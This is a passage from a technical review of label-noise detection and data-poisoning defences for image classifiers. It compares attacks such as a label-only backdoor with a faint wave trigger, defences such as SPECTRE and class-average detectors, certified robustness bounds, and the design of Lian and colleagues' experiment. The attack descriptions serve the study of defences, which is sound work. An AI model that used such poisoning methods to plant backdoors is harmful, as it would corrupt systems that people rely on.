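For the trucks, that is 2.7 points, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation between training runs. Dahme states that the bound holds for any network and any method of attack, but it holds only if the damage stays inside the rare class. If an attack on truck labels also made the classifier mistake 10 per cent of cars for trucks, overall accuracy would fall by another 8.4 points. The bound also depends on the rare class's share of the test set. In a test set with equal numbers from all six classes, trucks would make up 17 per cent, and misclassifying them all would cause an obvious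 drop in overall accuracy.

The bound is therefore mainly an argument for reporting accuracy separately for each class, which Dahme also recommends. The clean classifier's results for trucks would also be useful. If it had recognised nearly all of them, misclassifying 96 per cent should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. Accuracy did not fall, so either other classes improved by about as much or the clean classifier was already misclassifying many trucks as something other than cars. In the second case, the attack did less harm than its success rate suggests.

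Dahme also tried a backdoor, using a bright square added to the image of the sound that the network receives as the trigger. After this poisoning of 48 training examples of trucks, the network classified 94.9 per cent of test trucks as cars whether or not the square was present, so the trigger had no effect of its own. The result with the trigger alone would have looked like a successful backdoor, so it is worth testing a poisoned classifier on inputs without the trigger too.

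One of Dahme's proposed defences is for the owner of the data to compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the label files and check it again before training. This reveals any change made in between, but it does not test whether the labels are correct, so it cannot reveal labels that were already wrong when the labelling company delivered them.

### A backdoor planted through labels alone

Most backdoor attacks alter training images as well as labels, so a defender can look for both changes. In Dey and Islam's October 2026 study, the attacker changes only the training labels and adds the trigger only to images given to the finished classifier. The trigger is a faint wave pattern that changes each pixel by at most 6 brightness levels out of 255. After 1,500 (3 per cent) of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels were changed, a network classified 99.7 per cent of truck images containing the trigger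 as deer. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.6 to 89.5 per cent, a loss that a user could easily attribute to accidental noise.

Dey and Islam used this kind of attack in their comparison, described earlier, of the neighbour score on three sets of features. The table shows how well the score ranked the planted labels when the attack aimed to turn dogs into cats, along with its average precision for trucks and deer. Random scores would have an AUROC of 0.5 and an average precision of 0.03.

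| Source of the features | AUROC, dogs to cats | Average precision, dogs to cats | Average precision, trucks to deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| DINOv2, which never saw the labels | 0.967 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Same design as the first, trained on correct labels | 0.995 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

The score was barely better than chance for dogs and cats when computed from the poisoned network's features. The third row is a control that a defender could not use, because it requires the correct labels, and a defender who had those would not need a detector.

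Label-free features are an advantage only for detectors that compare an example with its recorded label. Activation clustering, an older defence, divides the images in each class into two groups by their features and treats the smaller group as suspect. Among images labelled "cat", its AUROC was 0.903 with the poisoned network's features but only 0.122 with DINOv2's. The method relies on a division within the class that the poisoned network creates when it learns the backdoor, and DINOv2 has learned no backdoor.

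### The cost of deletion

Dey and Islam also retrained the network after each defence had removed the examples it flagged. They compared a detector based on class averages of DINOv2 features with SPECTRE, a published defence that searches the features of a network trained on the poisoned labels. SPECTRE is a strong baseline, since the researchers who devised the label-only attack recommend it. Dey and Islam's version came close to the published results, so it was not a weakened copy. All figures for the poisoned data are averages over three runs.

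| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks to deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Trucks to deer | Correct labels (floor) | 0 | 92.6% | 0.1% |
| Dogs to cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs to cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
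| Dogs to cats | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |
| Dogs to cats | Correct labels (floor) | 0 | 92.6% | 6.1% |

For trucks and deer, both defences practically eliminated the backdoor. SPECTRE deleted 20 per cent of every class, while the class-average detector deleted 6 per cent of the data and left a more accurate classifier. Dey and Islam set the number of deletions without using the number of labels the attacker had changed. They instead counted the examples whose label differed from that of most of their neighbours, which any defender could do.

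The difference is larger when measured by correct labels lost. To catch 90 per cent of the labels planted for trucks and deer, the class-average detector had to delete 69 correctly labelled images and SPECTRE 8,555. Two other defences that search the poisoned network's features also deleted more than 8,000. Ranking examples by the poisoned network's loss, which takes the least computation if the network already exists, meant deleting 14,382.

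For dogs and cats, the class-average detector had to delete 2,082 correct labels to catch 90 per cent of the planted ones, and SPECTRE never caught that many, even when it deleted half of every class. If SPECTRE had been given the attacker's target class in advance, it would have caught 83 per cent while deleting 1,739 correct labels, so much of its disadvantage here comes from having to search all ten classes. A defender could not set any of these detectors to catch exactly 90 per cent, because that requires knowing which labels are planted.

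The class-average detector also takes less time to run. Extracting DINOv2 features for all of CIFAR-10 took about 8 per cent as long as training the network once. SPECTRE needs a complete training run first, so using it and then retraining takes about twice as long as training once.

### The part of the attack that remains

Dey and Islam tested two more attacks, automobiles to trucks and cats to dogs. After they applied the class-average detector, these attacks still succeeded on 24.6 and 24.4 per cent of triggered images, almost the same as the 24.3 per cent for dogs to cats, the other harder pair. Some of the dogs-to-cats rate is ordinary confusion between the two classes, but the rate is still about 18 points above the floor.

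These pairs are harder because the classes overlap. Before running the attacks, Dey and Islam counted, for every pair of classes in CIFAR-10, the images in one class that had the other class as at least half of their nearest neighbours. The count was 265 for dogs with cat neighbours and zero for trucks with deer neighbours. It was zero for the one pair on which the defence removed the backdoor and positive for the three on which it did not. The size of a positive count predicted little, since counts of 72, 82 and 265 went with practically identical success rates. Counting also requires correct labels, so it is more useful to researchers explaining results than to defenders predicting them.

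The evidence that pairs divide cleanly into easy and hard is weak. Of CIFAR-10's 90 ordered pairs of classes, 29 have a count of zero, and the study attacked only one of those. All its results come from one dataset, one network design and one number of changed labels. Dey and Islam also tested a second trigger, a small patch, but drew no conclusions from it about defences. Its attack success rate was only 32.4 per cent without any defence, compared with a published 99.9 per cent for a similar patch in all four corners.

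DINOv2 may also be unusually well suited to this dataset. It learned from web images much like CIFAR-10's, and a simple neighbour vote using its features classifies 96.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 correctly. Its features might not separate medical scans or satellite images into such clear groups, and the study did not test either.

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences, found that over 73 per cent of the evaluations used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and reran a selection of the defences on three datasets. Two defences combined good accuracy with fairly low attack success on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but neither did so on ImageNet-1K. Only one other defence worked well there, and the rest either left the backdoor active or ruined the classifier.

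### When the better detector gives less protection

To compare detectors fairly, Dey and Islam also had each one delete the same number of images before retraining. One of them was confident learning, applied to the same DINOv2 features. The results for the attack on dogs were:

| Detector (2,728 images deleted) | AUROC | Average precision | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.35 | 67.3% |
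| Class averages | 0.951 | 0.73 | 25.7% |

Confident learning had a higher AUROC than the class-average detector (0.959 against 0.951), but the attack succeeded 2.6 times as often when confident learning chose the deletions. This is partly because AUROC reflects the average rank of the planted labels, while deletion removes only the 2,728 top-ranked examples. With 48,500 correct labels, these AUROCs mean that a planted label ranked below about 1,990 correct ones on average for confident learning and about 2,380 for the class-average detector. The class-average detector put many more planted labels at the top and ranked some of the others very low. Those low ranks reduced its AUROC but had little effect on which examples were deleted.

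Confident learning also had a slightly higher AUROC for automobiles and trucks. The class-average detector had the higher average precision on all four pairs, so average precision would have been a better guide than AUROC here, though not a perfect one. A finer version of the neighbour score, based on similarities instead of counts, scored higher than the original on both measures, but the attack succeeded slightly more often against it, at 56.9 per cent compared with 53.6 for dogs and cats. That difference could be chance, since the success rate varied by about 2.5 points between runs of the class-average defence, but the gap of more than 40 points between confident learning and class averages is too large for that.

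Catching more planted labels does not always reduce attack success by much. Detectors generally do worse against an attacker who knows how they work, and Abad and colleagues found that only about 58 per cent of published defences consider such an attacker. Dey and Islam ran such a test on dogs and cats, with two detectors that each deleted 5 per cent of the data. One caught 28 per cent of the planted labels and the other 45 per cent, but the attack still succeeded 24.2 and 22.2 per cent of the time, respectively, a difference too small to establish from three runs. Each detector lowered the success rate by only 4 or 5 percentage points.

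Dey and Islam conclude that the benefit of deletion levels off, and suggest relabelling suspect examples or using a more tolerant loss function instead. The result fits that conclusion, but because both detectors left more than half of the planted labels in the data, it could equally mean that the attack keeps working until nearly all of its labels are removed. Deletion did remove the backdoor for trucks and deer, where the class-average detector could easily catch most of the planted labels.

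### Correct labels and false alarms

In a clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker alters a few training images but leaves their labels correct, so a dataset may contain a backdoor even if a detector finds no wrong labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends methods such as confident learning only for mislabelled poison. For clean-label attacks, it suggests examining the network's features or using training methods with guarantees.

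A defender also seldom knows whether an attack has happened, so a defence has to be tolerable when there is none. Most of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed do not discuss this case, even though a defence can then do serious harm. *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) studied classifiers that many participants train jointly on their own data. When nobody was attacking but the participants' data were very dissimilar, a defence based on each participant's reported accuracy wrongly excluded 18 of 20 honest participants on average.

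### Certified bounds

Experiments cover only attacks that somebody has tried. A certificate instead proves that a classifier's answer for a particular input would stay the same no matter which training labels an attacker changed, up to a stated number of them. It doesn't find the wrong labels or prove that the answer is right.

Suppose a user divides the training data into 1,000 parts without using the labels, trains a separate classifier on each part, and has the classifiers vote on each answer. For one photograph, 601 vote "truck", 390 vote "deer" and 9 vote for other classes. Each training label affects only one classifier, so changing a label can at most move one vote from "truck" to "deer", which narrows the gap by two. After any 105 label changes, "truck" would still win by at least 496 to 495, so the answer would stay the same.

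This bound is cautious because it assumes that one wrong label is always enough to change a classifier's vote. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues derived the first exact certificate for neural networks, which gives the true limit for each answer. It relies on a mathematical result that training an extremely wide network is equivalent to training a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier. This equivalence turns the search for the most harmful set of label changes into an optimisation problem that a computer can solve completely.

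Sabanayagam and colleagues studied how changed labels affect networks that classify linked items, such as scientific papers that cite one another. On one dataset with two classes and 20 labelled items, a standard network kept 86 per cent of its answers whichever single label the attacker changed. That figure fell to 56 per cent with two changed labels and 47 per cent with three.

Those percentages come from a joint certificate, which assumes that the attacker must choose one set of label changes for the whole test set, as a real attacker would. Certifying each input separately is stricter, because it allows the attacker a different set of changes for each input. With four of the 20 labels changed, the separate certificates guaranteed none of the answers, while the joint certificate still guaranteed more than 40 per cent for all the networks compared this way. Anyone reporting certified robustness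 therefore needs to state which kind of certificate they used.

The exact method is practical only for a few hundred labelled examples. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) made it fast enough for CIFAR-10 by limiting how strongly the classifier can respond to individual examples. Some correct answers remained certified with up to 1,000 labels (2 per cent of the training set) changed, while the earlier voting method certified none beyond 500.

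Exact certificates can also be combined with voting, where the training data is divided into parts and a classifier is trained on each. In tests with 10 parts, half of the correctly classified test images were safe against at least 219 changed labels. With 1,000 parts the number fell to 173, so dividing the data more finely weakened the guarantee and required far more classifiers. The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For ordinary networks they are approximate, and the approximation improves with width.

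Label certificates cover only attacks that leave the images unchanged. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) extends certification to attackers who can also alter training images and add a trigger to the test image, within set limits. The method trains many classifiers on random samples of the data with random noise added, then averages their answers. It needed 1,000 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for MNIST. Adding noise to the labels improved the guarantees only on two-class problems, probably because each example has one label and corrupting it destroys most of what the classifier could learn from that example.

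Current certificates do not yet cover the attacks described here. The label-only backdoor changed 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues could still certify some answers against 1,000 changed labels, but they could certify half of their correct answers only against about a seventh as many changes as the backdoor made.

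## Varying all the factors at once in a designed experiment

Most of the tests described so far vary one factor at a time, such as the noise rate or the length of training. A user's data can differ from the test data in several ways at once, and the combined effect of two changes is not always the sum of their separate effects. Lian and colleagues therefore varied a detector's settings and the properties of its training data together, in an experiment with 10,000 runs. They then fitted a statistical model to the results to predict how well the detector would work in combinations they had not tried. They called this framework Do-AIQ in their 2022 preprint and QE-AI in the version published in 2025.

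### Interactions between factors

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Box (1989), in *Do Interactions Matter?*, gives an example from a manufacturer of rolling bearings. An engineer tested all eight combinations of two heat treatments, two fits between the balls and the outer ring, and two cages for holding the balls. The cage made little difference. Changing the heat treatment and the fit together made the bearings last five times as long. Manufacturers had made such bearings for decades, and Box thinks they missed this improvement because most engineers changed only one factor at a time.

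The same thing could happen with a detector that has two settings. In this invented example, the figures are the share of wrong labels found:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss weight | 50% | 50% |
| High loss weight | 50% | 90% |

If results change only when two settings are both high, a tester who starts with both low and raises one at a time will see no change, and may conclude that neither matters. *ExaTune* (2026) measures such an interaction by taking the share of the variation in results that the two factors explain jointly and subtracting the shares that each explains alone. In this example, each setting alone explains a third of the variation and the two together explain all of it, so the interaction accounts for the remaining third.

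Changing one factor at a time also makes poor use of the runs. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) compares 100 such runs with 96 runs that cover all 16 combinations of four two-level factors, six times each. In the second design, every run helps measure the effect of every factor, so each comparison has 48 runs on each side. If the 100 runs were split evenly between a baseline and four single changes, each comparison would have only 20 runs on each side.

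Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because *k* factors at *L* levels each give *L*ᵏ combinations. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) accepts changing one factor at a time as a starting point when there are many factors and little time. Class imbalance is especially hard to cover because it depends on the share of every class. Even in steps of 10 percentage points, there are 92,378 ways to divide a dataset between ten classes. Lian and colleagues needed a small selection of combinations that still represented the whole range.

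### The autoencoder detector

They tested a detector that Pulastya and colleagues had introduced in 2021. Its main part is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, here 100, and then tries to rebuild the image from them. For each number, the network produces a mean and a spread and draws a value at random from that range. A small classifier also tries to predict the recorded label from the same 100 numbers. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

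Loss = *w* × (autoencoder loss) + (1 − *w*) × (classifier loss)

The autoencoder loss penalises poor reconstructions and compressed values that stray too far from a standard bell curve. The classifier loss is cross-entropy. As *w* rises from 0 to 1, the network goes from learning mainly from the labels, including the wrong ones, to learning mainly from the images. Pulastya and colleagues gave the two losses equal weight.

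After training, the detector looks for images that differ from others with the same recorded label. For each feature, it computes the median across the images with that label and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance from the median. A value is an outlier if it is more than α MADs from the median. The detector flags an image if its number of outliers exceeds a cut-off.

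Suppose one feature has a median of 0.20 and a MAD of 0.10 among images labelled "7". An image with a value of 0.40 is 0.20 from the median, so it is outlying when α is 1.5 (a threshold of 0.15) but not when α is 3 (a threshold of 0.30). When α is 1, half of all values are outlying, because the MAD is the median distance from the median. If the values follow a normal distribution, the share is about 31 per cent when α is 1.5 and 4 per cent when α is 3.

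The two papers describe this score differently. Pulastya and colleagues count outliers among the 100 compressed numbers, and only those above the median. Lian and colleagues describe counting outliers in both directions among the 784 pixels of the reconstructed image, so their results may not apply exactly to the original detector.

### Factors and responses

Lian and colleagues varied the two settings of the detector and three properties of the data:

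| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Loss weight | From 500 to 1 in favour of the classifier to 500 to 1 in favour of the autoencoder |
| Deviation threshold α | 1 to 3 |
| Noise rate | 10 to 50% |
| Class shares | Ten shares that add up to 100% |
| Dataset | MNIST or Fashion-MNIST |

The published version puts the loss weight on a scale from −500 to 500. A value of 3 means that the autoencoder loss has three times the weight of the classifier loss, and −3 means the reverse. If 20 values are spread evenly over this scale, about 18 give one loss more than 50 times the weight of the other, so the experiment provides little information about the equal weights that Pulastya and colleagues used.

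Lian and colleagues produced each set of class shares by drawing images at random from each class, allowing repeats, until they had 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They added symmetric noise to the training labels at the same rate in every class. The test labels stayed correct, but the test set had the same class shares as the training set, so poor accuracy on a rare class had little effect on overall accuracy.

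Noise and class imbalance can be expected to interact, because symmetric noise leaves rare classes with a larger share of wrong labels than common ones. A class that makes up 2 per cent of the training set has 1,200 images. At a noise rate of 30 per cent, 840 of them keep their label, while about 1,960 images from other classes receive it by mistake. About 70 per cent of the images with that label are then wrong, compared with 17 per cent for a class that makes up 19 per cent of the data. The detector compares each image with the median for its recorded class, so the rare class's median is computed mostly from images that do not belong there. Wrong labels outnumber right ones in any class with a true share below about 4.5 per cent at this noise rate, and below 10 per cent at 50 per cent noise.

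The experiment measures two responses, detection accuracy and prediction accuracy. Detection accuracy here means recall, so flagging every example would maximise it. Prediction accuracy may not measure the benefit of cleaning, because Lian and colleagues do not describe deleting the flagged examples and retraining, and it is unclear whether the term refers to the classifier inside the detector or to a separate network.

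### Choosing the class shares

The selected class shares should be spread out so that every possible dataset is reasonably close to one that was tested. Statisticians call this a space-filling design. Spreading out the points in the full space is not enough, because usually only a few factors matter, nobody knows in advance which ones, and points that are far apart overall may be nearly identical in those few. *Uniform Maximum Projection Designs for Computer Experiments* (2026) notes that it is easy to cover the range of each factor separately but harder to cover every combination of factors at the same time.

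Joseph, Gul and Ba (2015), in *Maximum projection designs for computer experiments*, proposed a criterion for this purpose, which Lian and colleagues adapted to class shares. If *x*ᵢₗ is the share of class *l* in dataset *i*, each pair of datasets *i* and *j* adds a penalty:

Penalty = 1 / [(*x*ᵢ₁ − *x*ⱼ₁)² × (*x*ᵢ₂ − *x*ⱼ₂)² × … × (*x*ᵢₘ − *x*ⱼₘ)²]

Among designs in which the shares in each dataset add up to one, the best has the lowest total penalty over all pairs. The formula multiplies the differences, so a pair gets a high penalty if its datasets are close in even one class.

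An example with three classes shows how this works. Dataset A has class shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, B has 50, 20 and 30, and C has 20, 55 and 25.

| Pair | Differences in the three shares | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 | 250,000 |
| A and C | 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 | 4,444 |
| B and C | 0.30, 0.35, 0.05 | 36,281 |

The total is 290,725, and B contributes to nearly all of it. Replacing B with a dataset D, with shares of 10, 15 and 75 per cent, reduces the total to 7,365. A dataset with shares of 10, 30 and 60 per cent would not be allowed alongside A, even though the two are far apart, because both have 30 per cent in the second class, which makes the penalty infinite. If only the second class's share affected the detector, testing both datasets would repeat the same test.

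Lian and colleagues search for a good design as follows:

1. Build a large set of candidate datasets. These include datasets with one class only, equal mixtures of several classes, and points on the lines between them.
2. Choose the required number of candidates at random as a starting design.
3. Find the dataset that contributes most to the total penalty and replace it with another candidate.
4. If the total falls, adjust the new dataset's shares continuously to reduce it further, keeping their sum at one. If not, try another candidate.
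5. Stop when the improvement becomes negligible or 10,000 replacements have failed.

Anyone repeating this procedure will have to deal with ties. Many candidates have a share of exactly zero in some class, so a random starting design will often contain ties, which make the penalty infinite. Replacing one dataset leaves the penalty infinite if other ties remain. Lian and colleagues do not explain how they avoided this problem.

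The criterion also favours points near the boundaries, as Joseph and colleagues acknowledge. Near a boundary for class shares, some class is almost absent, so the design may cover severe imbalance better than mild imbalance. This does not greatly concern Joseph and colleagues, because they aim to predict results between the tested points. *Robust designs for Gaussian process emulation of computer experiments* (2025) proposes a correction for more even coverage.

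### The exponent in the proposition

Lian and colleagues give a theoretical justification for the criterion. They assume that the distance between two datasets gives each class its own weight, and that every set of weights is equally likely because nobody knows which classes matter. They show that a standard measure of crowding, averaged over all these weights, is then proportional to the total penalty above.

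The preprint and the published version state this result differently. In the preprint, Lian and colleagues raise each difference to the power 2*m*, where *m* is the number of classes, while the published version uses the power 2. The published version is right, and agrees with the original theorem of Joseph and colleagues. With two classes, if *a* and *b* are the squared differences and *t* is the weight on the first class, the average is:

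∫₀¹ [*ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*]⁻² d*t* = 1/(*ab*)

Each squared difference appears once, so each difference is raised to the power 2. The preprint's formula would give 4, but this mistake did not affect the design because the preprint uses the correct power in the criterion and its proof.

### Did the design fill the space?

Lian and colleagues compared their design with one from the Kennard–Stone algorithm, an older method that *Space-filling designs for mixtures* also examines. They used two measures calculated from the distance between each point and its nearest neighbour, and treated higher values of both as better.

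The first measure, coverage, is the standard deviation of these distances divided by their mean. A low value means the points are close to a regular grid (Franco, *Coverage*, part of the documentation for a software package on experimental design). The second measure is the largest of these distances, whereas the usual version is the smallest (Franco, *Mindist measure*).

For example, if four points are each 0.3 from their nearest neighbour, coverage is zero and the largest distance is 0.3. If the points instead form two pairs, 0.1 apart in one pair and 0.5 apart in the other, coverage is 0.67 and the largest distance is 0.5. Both measures are higher for the uneven design.

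For 50 datasets, coverage was 0.151 for the new design and 0.029 for Kennard–Stone. By the standard interpretation, lower coverage means more regular spacing, so Kennard–Stone spread its points more regularly, as it also did for 100, 150 and 200 datasets. The comparison therefore does not support the claim that the new design fills the space better. The new design may still have been a reasonable choice, because its criterion is mainly meant to separate points in each class, which coverage does not measure.

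### Two thousand settings

Lian and colleagues combined the class shares with the other factors by crossing them, which means testing every selected value of one group with every selected value of the other. The published version gives only the total of 2,000 settings, but a table in the preprint shows how they arrived at it:

2 datasets × 20 combinations of loss weight, threshold and noise rate × 50 sets of class shares = 2,000 settings

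The experiment ran each setting five times, for 10,000 runs in total. Its 20 combinations of factor values came from a Latin hypercube, a method that divides each factor's range into 20 bands and uses each band once.

The experiment runs all 50 sets of class shares with each combination of noise rate, loss weight and threshold, so it can show whether the effect of imbalance depends on the detector's settings. But there are only 20 of these combinations, because each of the 20 noise rates comes with a single loss weight and a single threshold. Repeating them with other class shares adds no new combinations of these three factors.

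### Detection results

The noise rate, or share of wrong labels, had the largest effect on detection. In the published version, detection accuracy generally falls as the noise rate rises, with abrupt drops above 35 per cent. The preprint describes the decline as almost a straight line. Both versions give identical errors for the main statistical model, so they probably analyse the same runs. The difference is more likely to come from how they plot the results.

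The loss weight also mattered, especially when it favoured the classifier. In that case, according to the preprint, average detection accuracy on Fashion-MNIST stayed below 76 per cent. When the weight favoured the autoencoder, accuracy was around 91 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and 93 per cent on MNIST. Plausibly, a heavily weighted classifier makes the network fit its features to the wrong labels, as in the earlier experiments on memorisation, but Lian and colleagues did not test this.

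With only 20 combinations, it is hard to separate the effect of the noise rate from that of the loss weight. If every combination favouring the classifier gave poor detection, those results would depart from a straight-line relationship with noise, unless those combinations also had the highest noise rates. We could not then tell whether the noise or the loss weight was responsible. The preprint lists only three of the combinations. The one favouring the classifier has a noise rate of 34.5 per cent, and the other two have rates of 19.0 and 24.3 per cent. Three combinations are too few to show which effect was responsible, but the sharp fall above 35 per cent may partly reflect the loss weights that happened to be paired with those noise rates.

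The results for the deviation threshold have the same problem. On MNIST, the preprint reports the highest average detection accuracy, 95.42 per cent, both at a loss-weight ratio of 154.92 and at a threshold of 1.7732. These two settings evidently belong to the same combination, so the peak cannot be attributed to either one alone.

It is also doubtful that a moderate threshold finds the most wrong labels. For a given trained network and cut-off, raising the threshold α cannot increase the number of outlying values in each image. The detector therefore flags the same images or fewer, and its recall cannot rise. Lian and colleagues report peaks at thresholds around 2, however, and suggest that tuning the threshold can partly offset the effect of noise. Those peaks must come from the loss weights and noise rates used with those thresholds, from a cut-off that changed between settings, or from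 a measure other than recall. They do not state what cut-off they used.

Lian and colleagues also found that, among settings that averaged above about 70 per cent detection accuracy, those with higher averages gave more consistent results. Some settings with poor detection were also consistent, because the detector reliably missed many errors. The first pattern is partly to be expected, because a percentage has less room to vary as it approaches 100.

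### Class imbalance

Class imbalance had a smaller effect than the noise rate. Lian and colleagues measured imbalance by the variance of the ten class shares, which is zero when all classes are the same size. Average detection accuracy fell slightly as the variance rose, but it differed widely among datasets with similar variance. They conclude that imbalance is not a substantial factor in detection. Prediction accuracy was consistently high when the classes were nearly equal in size.

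This detector may cope with imbalance better than some others because it compares each image with the median and spread of its recorded class. Classes with more varied images get a wider tolerance. George and colleagues describe another adjustment, which puts the scores of all classes on a common scale.

But recall does not measure whether a detector flags too many correct labels in rare classes, as the uncalibrated detectors that Chibane and colleagues tested did. In the example with a class of 1,200 images, the detector could flag all 840 correct labels without lowering its recall. *CARE* (2026) attributes this over-flagging to using one threshold for every class, which rejects correct labels in rare classes and keeps confidently predicted wrong labels in common ones.

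Other evidence also suggests that imbalance may not be minor. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods of training with wrong labels on seven medical datasets. It found that imbalance affected the methods that try to select correctly labelled examples, and its own improvement includes a separate threshold for each class. Imbalance can have a small average effect on recall in two collections of simple images and still have a serious effect on a rare disease.

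### The effect of the dataset

The dataset affected prediction accuracy much more than detection accuracy. The best average detection accuracy was 95.4 per cent on MNIST and 93.9 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, both reached with the same loss weight, whereas prediction accuracy was much higher on MNIST. Lian and colleagues suggest that detection depends on differences between right and wrong labels within a class, while prediction depends more on the main content of the images.

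Clothes are harder to classify than digits even without added errors, as the results of Khan and Abusaqer showed, and this simpler explanation accounts for much of the gap in prediction. Dividing each result by the accuracy of a classifier trained on correct labels would better show how much damage the wrong labels did in each dataset.

The similarity in detection does not extend to harder datasets. Pulastya and colleagues had already tested the detector on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with both pairflip noise and random errors. The table gives the share of all labels, right and wrong, that the detector classified correctly when 40 per cent were wrong. A detector that flagged nothing would score 60 per cent.

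| Dataset | Random errors | Pairflip noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.5% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.8% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 61.2% |

With random errors, the detector's scores on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST differ by only 4 points, but its scores on MNIST and CIFAR-100 differ by 12. With pairflip noise, the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-100 is 33 points, and on CIFAR-100 the detector does barely better than flagging nothing. The dataset and the kind of error therefore interact strongly, which an experiment with two similar datasets and one kind of error could not reveal.

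The CIFAR-10 results also show that recall alone can be misleading. The precision and recall that Pulastya and colleagues report for correct labels imply that the detector found about 76 per cent of the random errors and 80 per cent of the pairflip errors. It therefore did slightly better on pairflip noise by the 2025 paper's definition of detection accuracy. But it flagged 40 per cent of the correct labels in the pairflip test, compared with 9 per cent in the test with random errors.

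### Predicting settings that nobody has tested

Lian and colleagues used a Gaussian process to predict the results of untested settings. This is a statistical model that assumes similar settings give similar results. For two settings a distance *d* apart, it assumes a correlation of:

Correlation = exp(−*d*²/ϑ), multiplied by ρ if the datasets differ

The parameter ϑ controls how quickly the similarity fades with distance, and ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, controls how much MNIST results reveal about Fashion-MNIST. A third parameter allows for random differences between repeated runs. The model estimates all three from the results. The main text of the published version mistakenly applies ρ when the datasets are the same, but the appendix correctly applies it when they differ.

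The model predicts the result for a new setting by combining the known results, weighting them according to how strongly each correlates with the new setting and with the others. It also calculates the prediction's variance, which is small near tested settings and grows further away. For example, if the only tested setting gave a detection accuracy of 90 per cent and its correlation with the new setting is 0.8, the prediction is 0.8 × 90 = 72 per cent. The variance is 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent, of what it would be with no data.

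The prediction is lower than 90 per cent because Lian and colleagues set the model's overall average to zero for simplicity. This has little effect when many tested settings are nearby. When none are close, the predicted accuracy drifts towards zero, so the model should not be used for noise rates or loss weights well outside the tested range.

Lian and colleagues call the model an additive Gaussian process because it can add a separate process for each further dataset. With only two datasets, it has a single process, so nothing is added. The model also uses the same ϑ for all continuous factors, so the distance it computes between settings depends on the units. A change of 50 in the loss-weight ratio would outweigh any possible change in the noise rate unless the factors were first put on a common scale, and they do not say whether they did this.

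They fitted the model, a linear regression and a random forest to 80 per cent of the runs and tested all three on the remaining 20 per cent. The table shows each model's typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) and the share of the variation it explained.

| Model | Prediction accuracy: typical error | Variation explained | Detection accuracy: typical error | Variation explained |
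|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.9 points | 98.6% | 0.8 points | 99.8% |
| Random forest | 0.9 points | 98.5% | 1.4 points | 99.4% |
| Linear regression | 2.4 points | 90.2% | 5.3 points | 90.0% |

Both versions of the paper give the two typical errors for linear regression the other way round, almost certainly by mistake. A model's mean squared error and the share of variation it explains together determine the total variation in the results. The totals calculated for the Gaussian process and the random forest are similar, and the total for linear regression matches them only if its two errors are swapped.

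On these figures, the Gaussian process was clearly better than the random forest for detection and about equal to it for prediction. Linear regression assumes that each factor has a constant effect that doesn't depend on the others, so its poor results suggest that some effects are nonlinear or that the factors interact.

### The split between training and test runs

The small errors do not show that the model can predict untested settings. Lian and colleagues split all the experimental data 80/20 into training and test sets and do not mention keeping the five repeats of each setting together. If they split the runs at random, the chance that all four other repeats of a test run were also in the test set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. Only about 3 of the 2,000 test runs would then come from a setting absent from the training data. For the rest, a table of each setting's average result in the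 training runs might have predicted almost as well as the model.

Keeping the repeats together would improve the test but still leave it too easy, because the training runs would include the same loss weight, threshold and noise rate with other class shares, and these shares had only a small effect on detection. A stricter test would hold out every run for four of the 20 combinations (also 2,000 runs) and predict those from the other 16. This would show whether the model could predict detection at a new noise rate with new settings, which is what a user would want.

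The uncertainty estimates also need testing. If the model gives a 95 per cent interval for each prediction, about 95 per cent of the held-out results should fall inside those intervals. Lian and colleagues present the uncertainty estimates as one of the model's main advantages but do not report this check.

### Designing an experiment with an attacker

Lian and colleagues present their framework partly as a way to assess defences against data poisoning, but their experiment has no attacker. All the errors are random and spread over every class, and the lowest noise rate is 10 per cent. The attacks on truck recordings and CIFAR-10 described earlier needed only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the labels, all deliberately chosen.

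The same approach could cover attacks if the factors included the number of planted labels, the examples' original class, the class the attacker assigns to them and how the attacker selects them. The experiment would also need to measure precision and attack success rate. Including several detectors and more varied datasets would make sense too, since Lian and colleagues studied only one detector.

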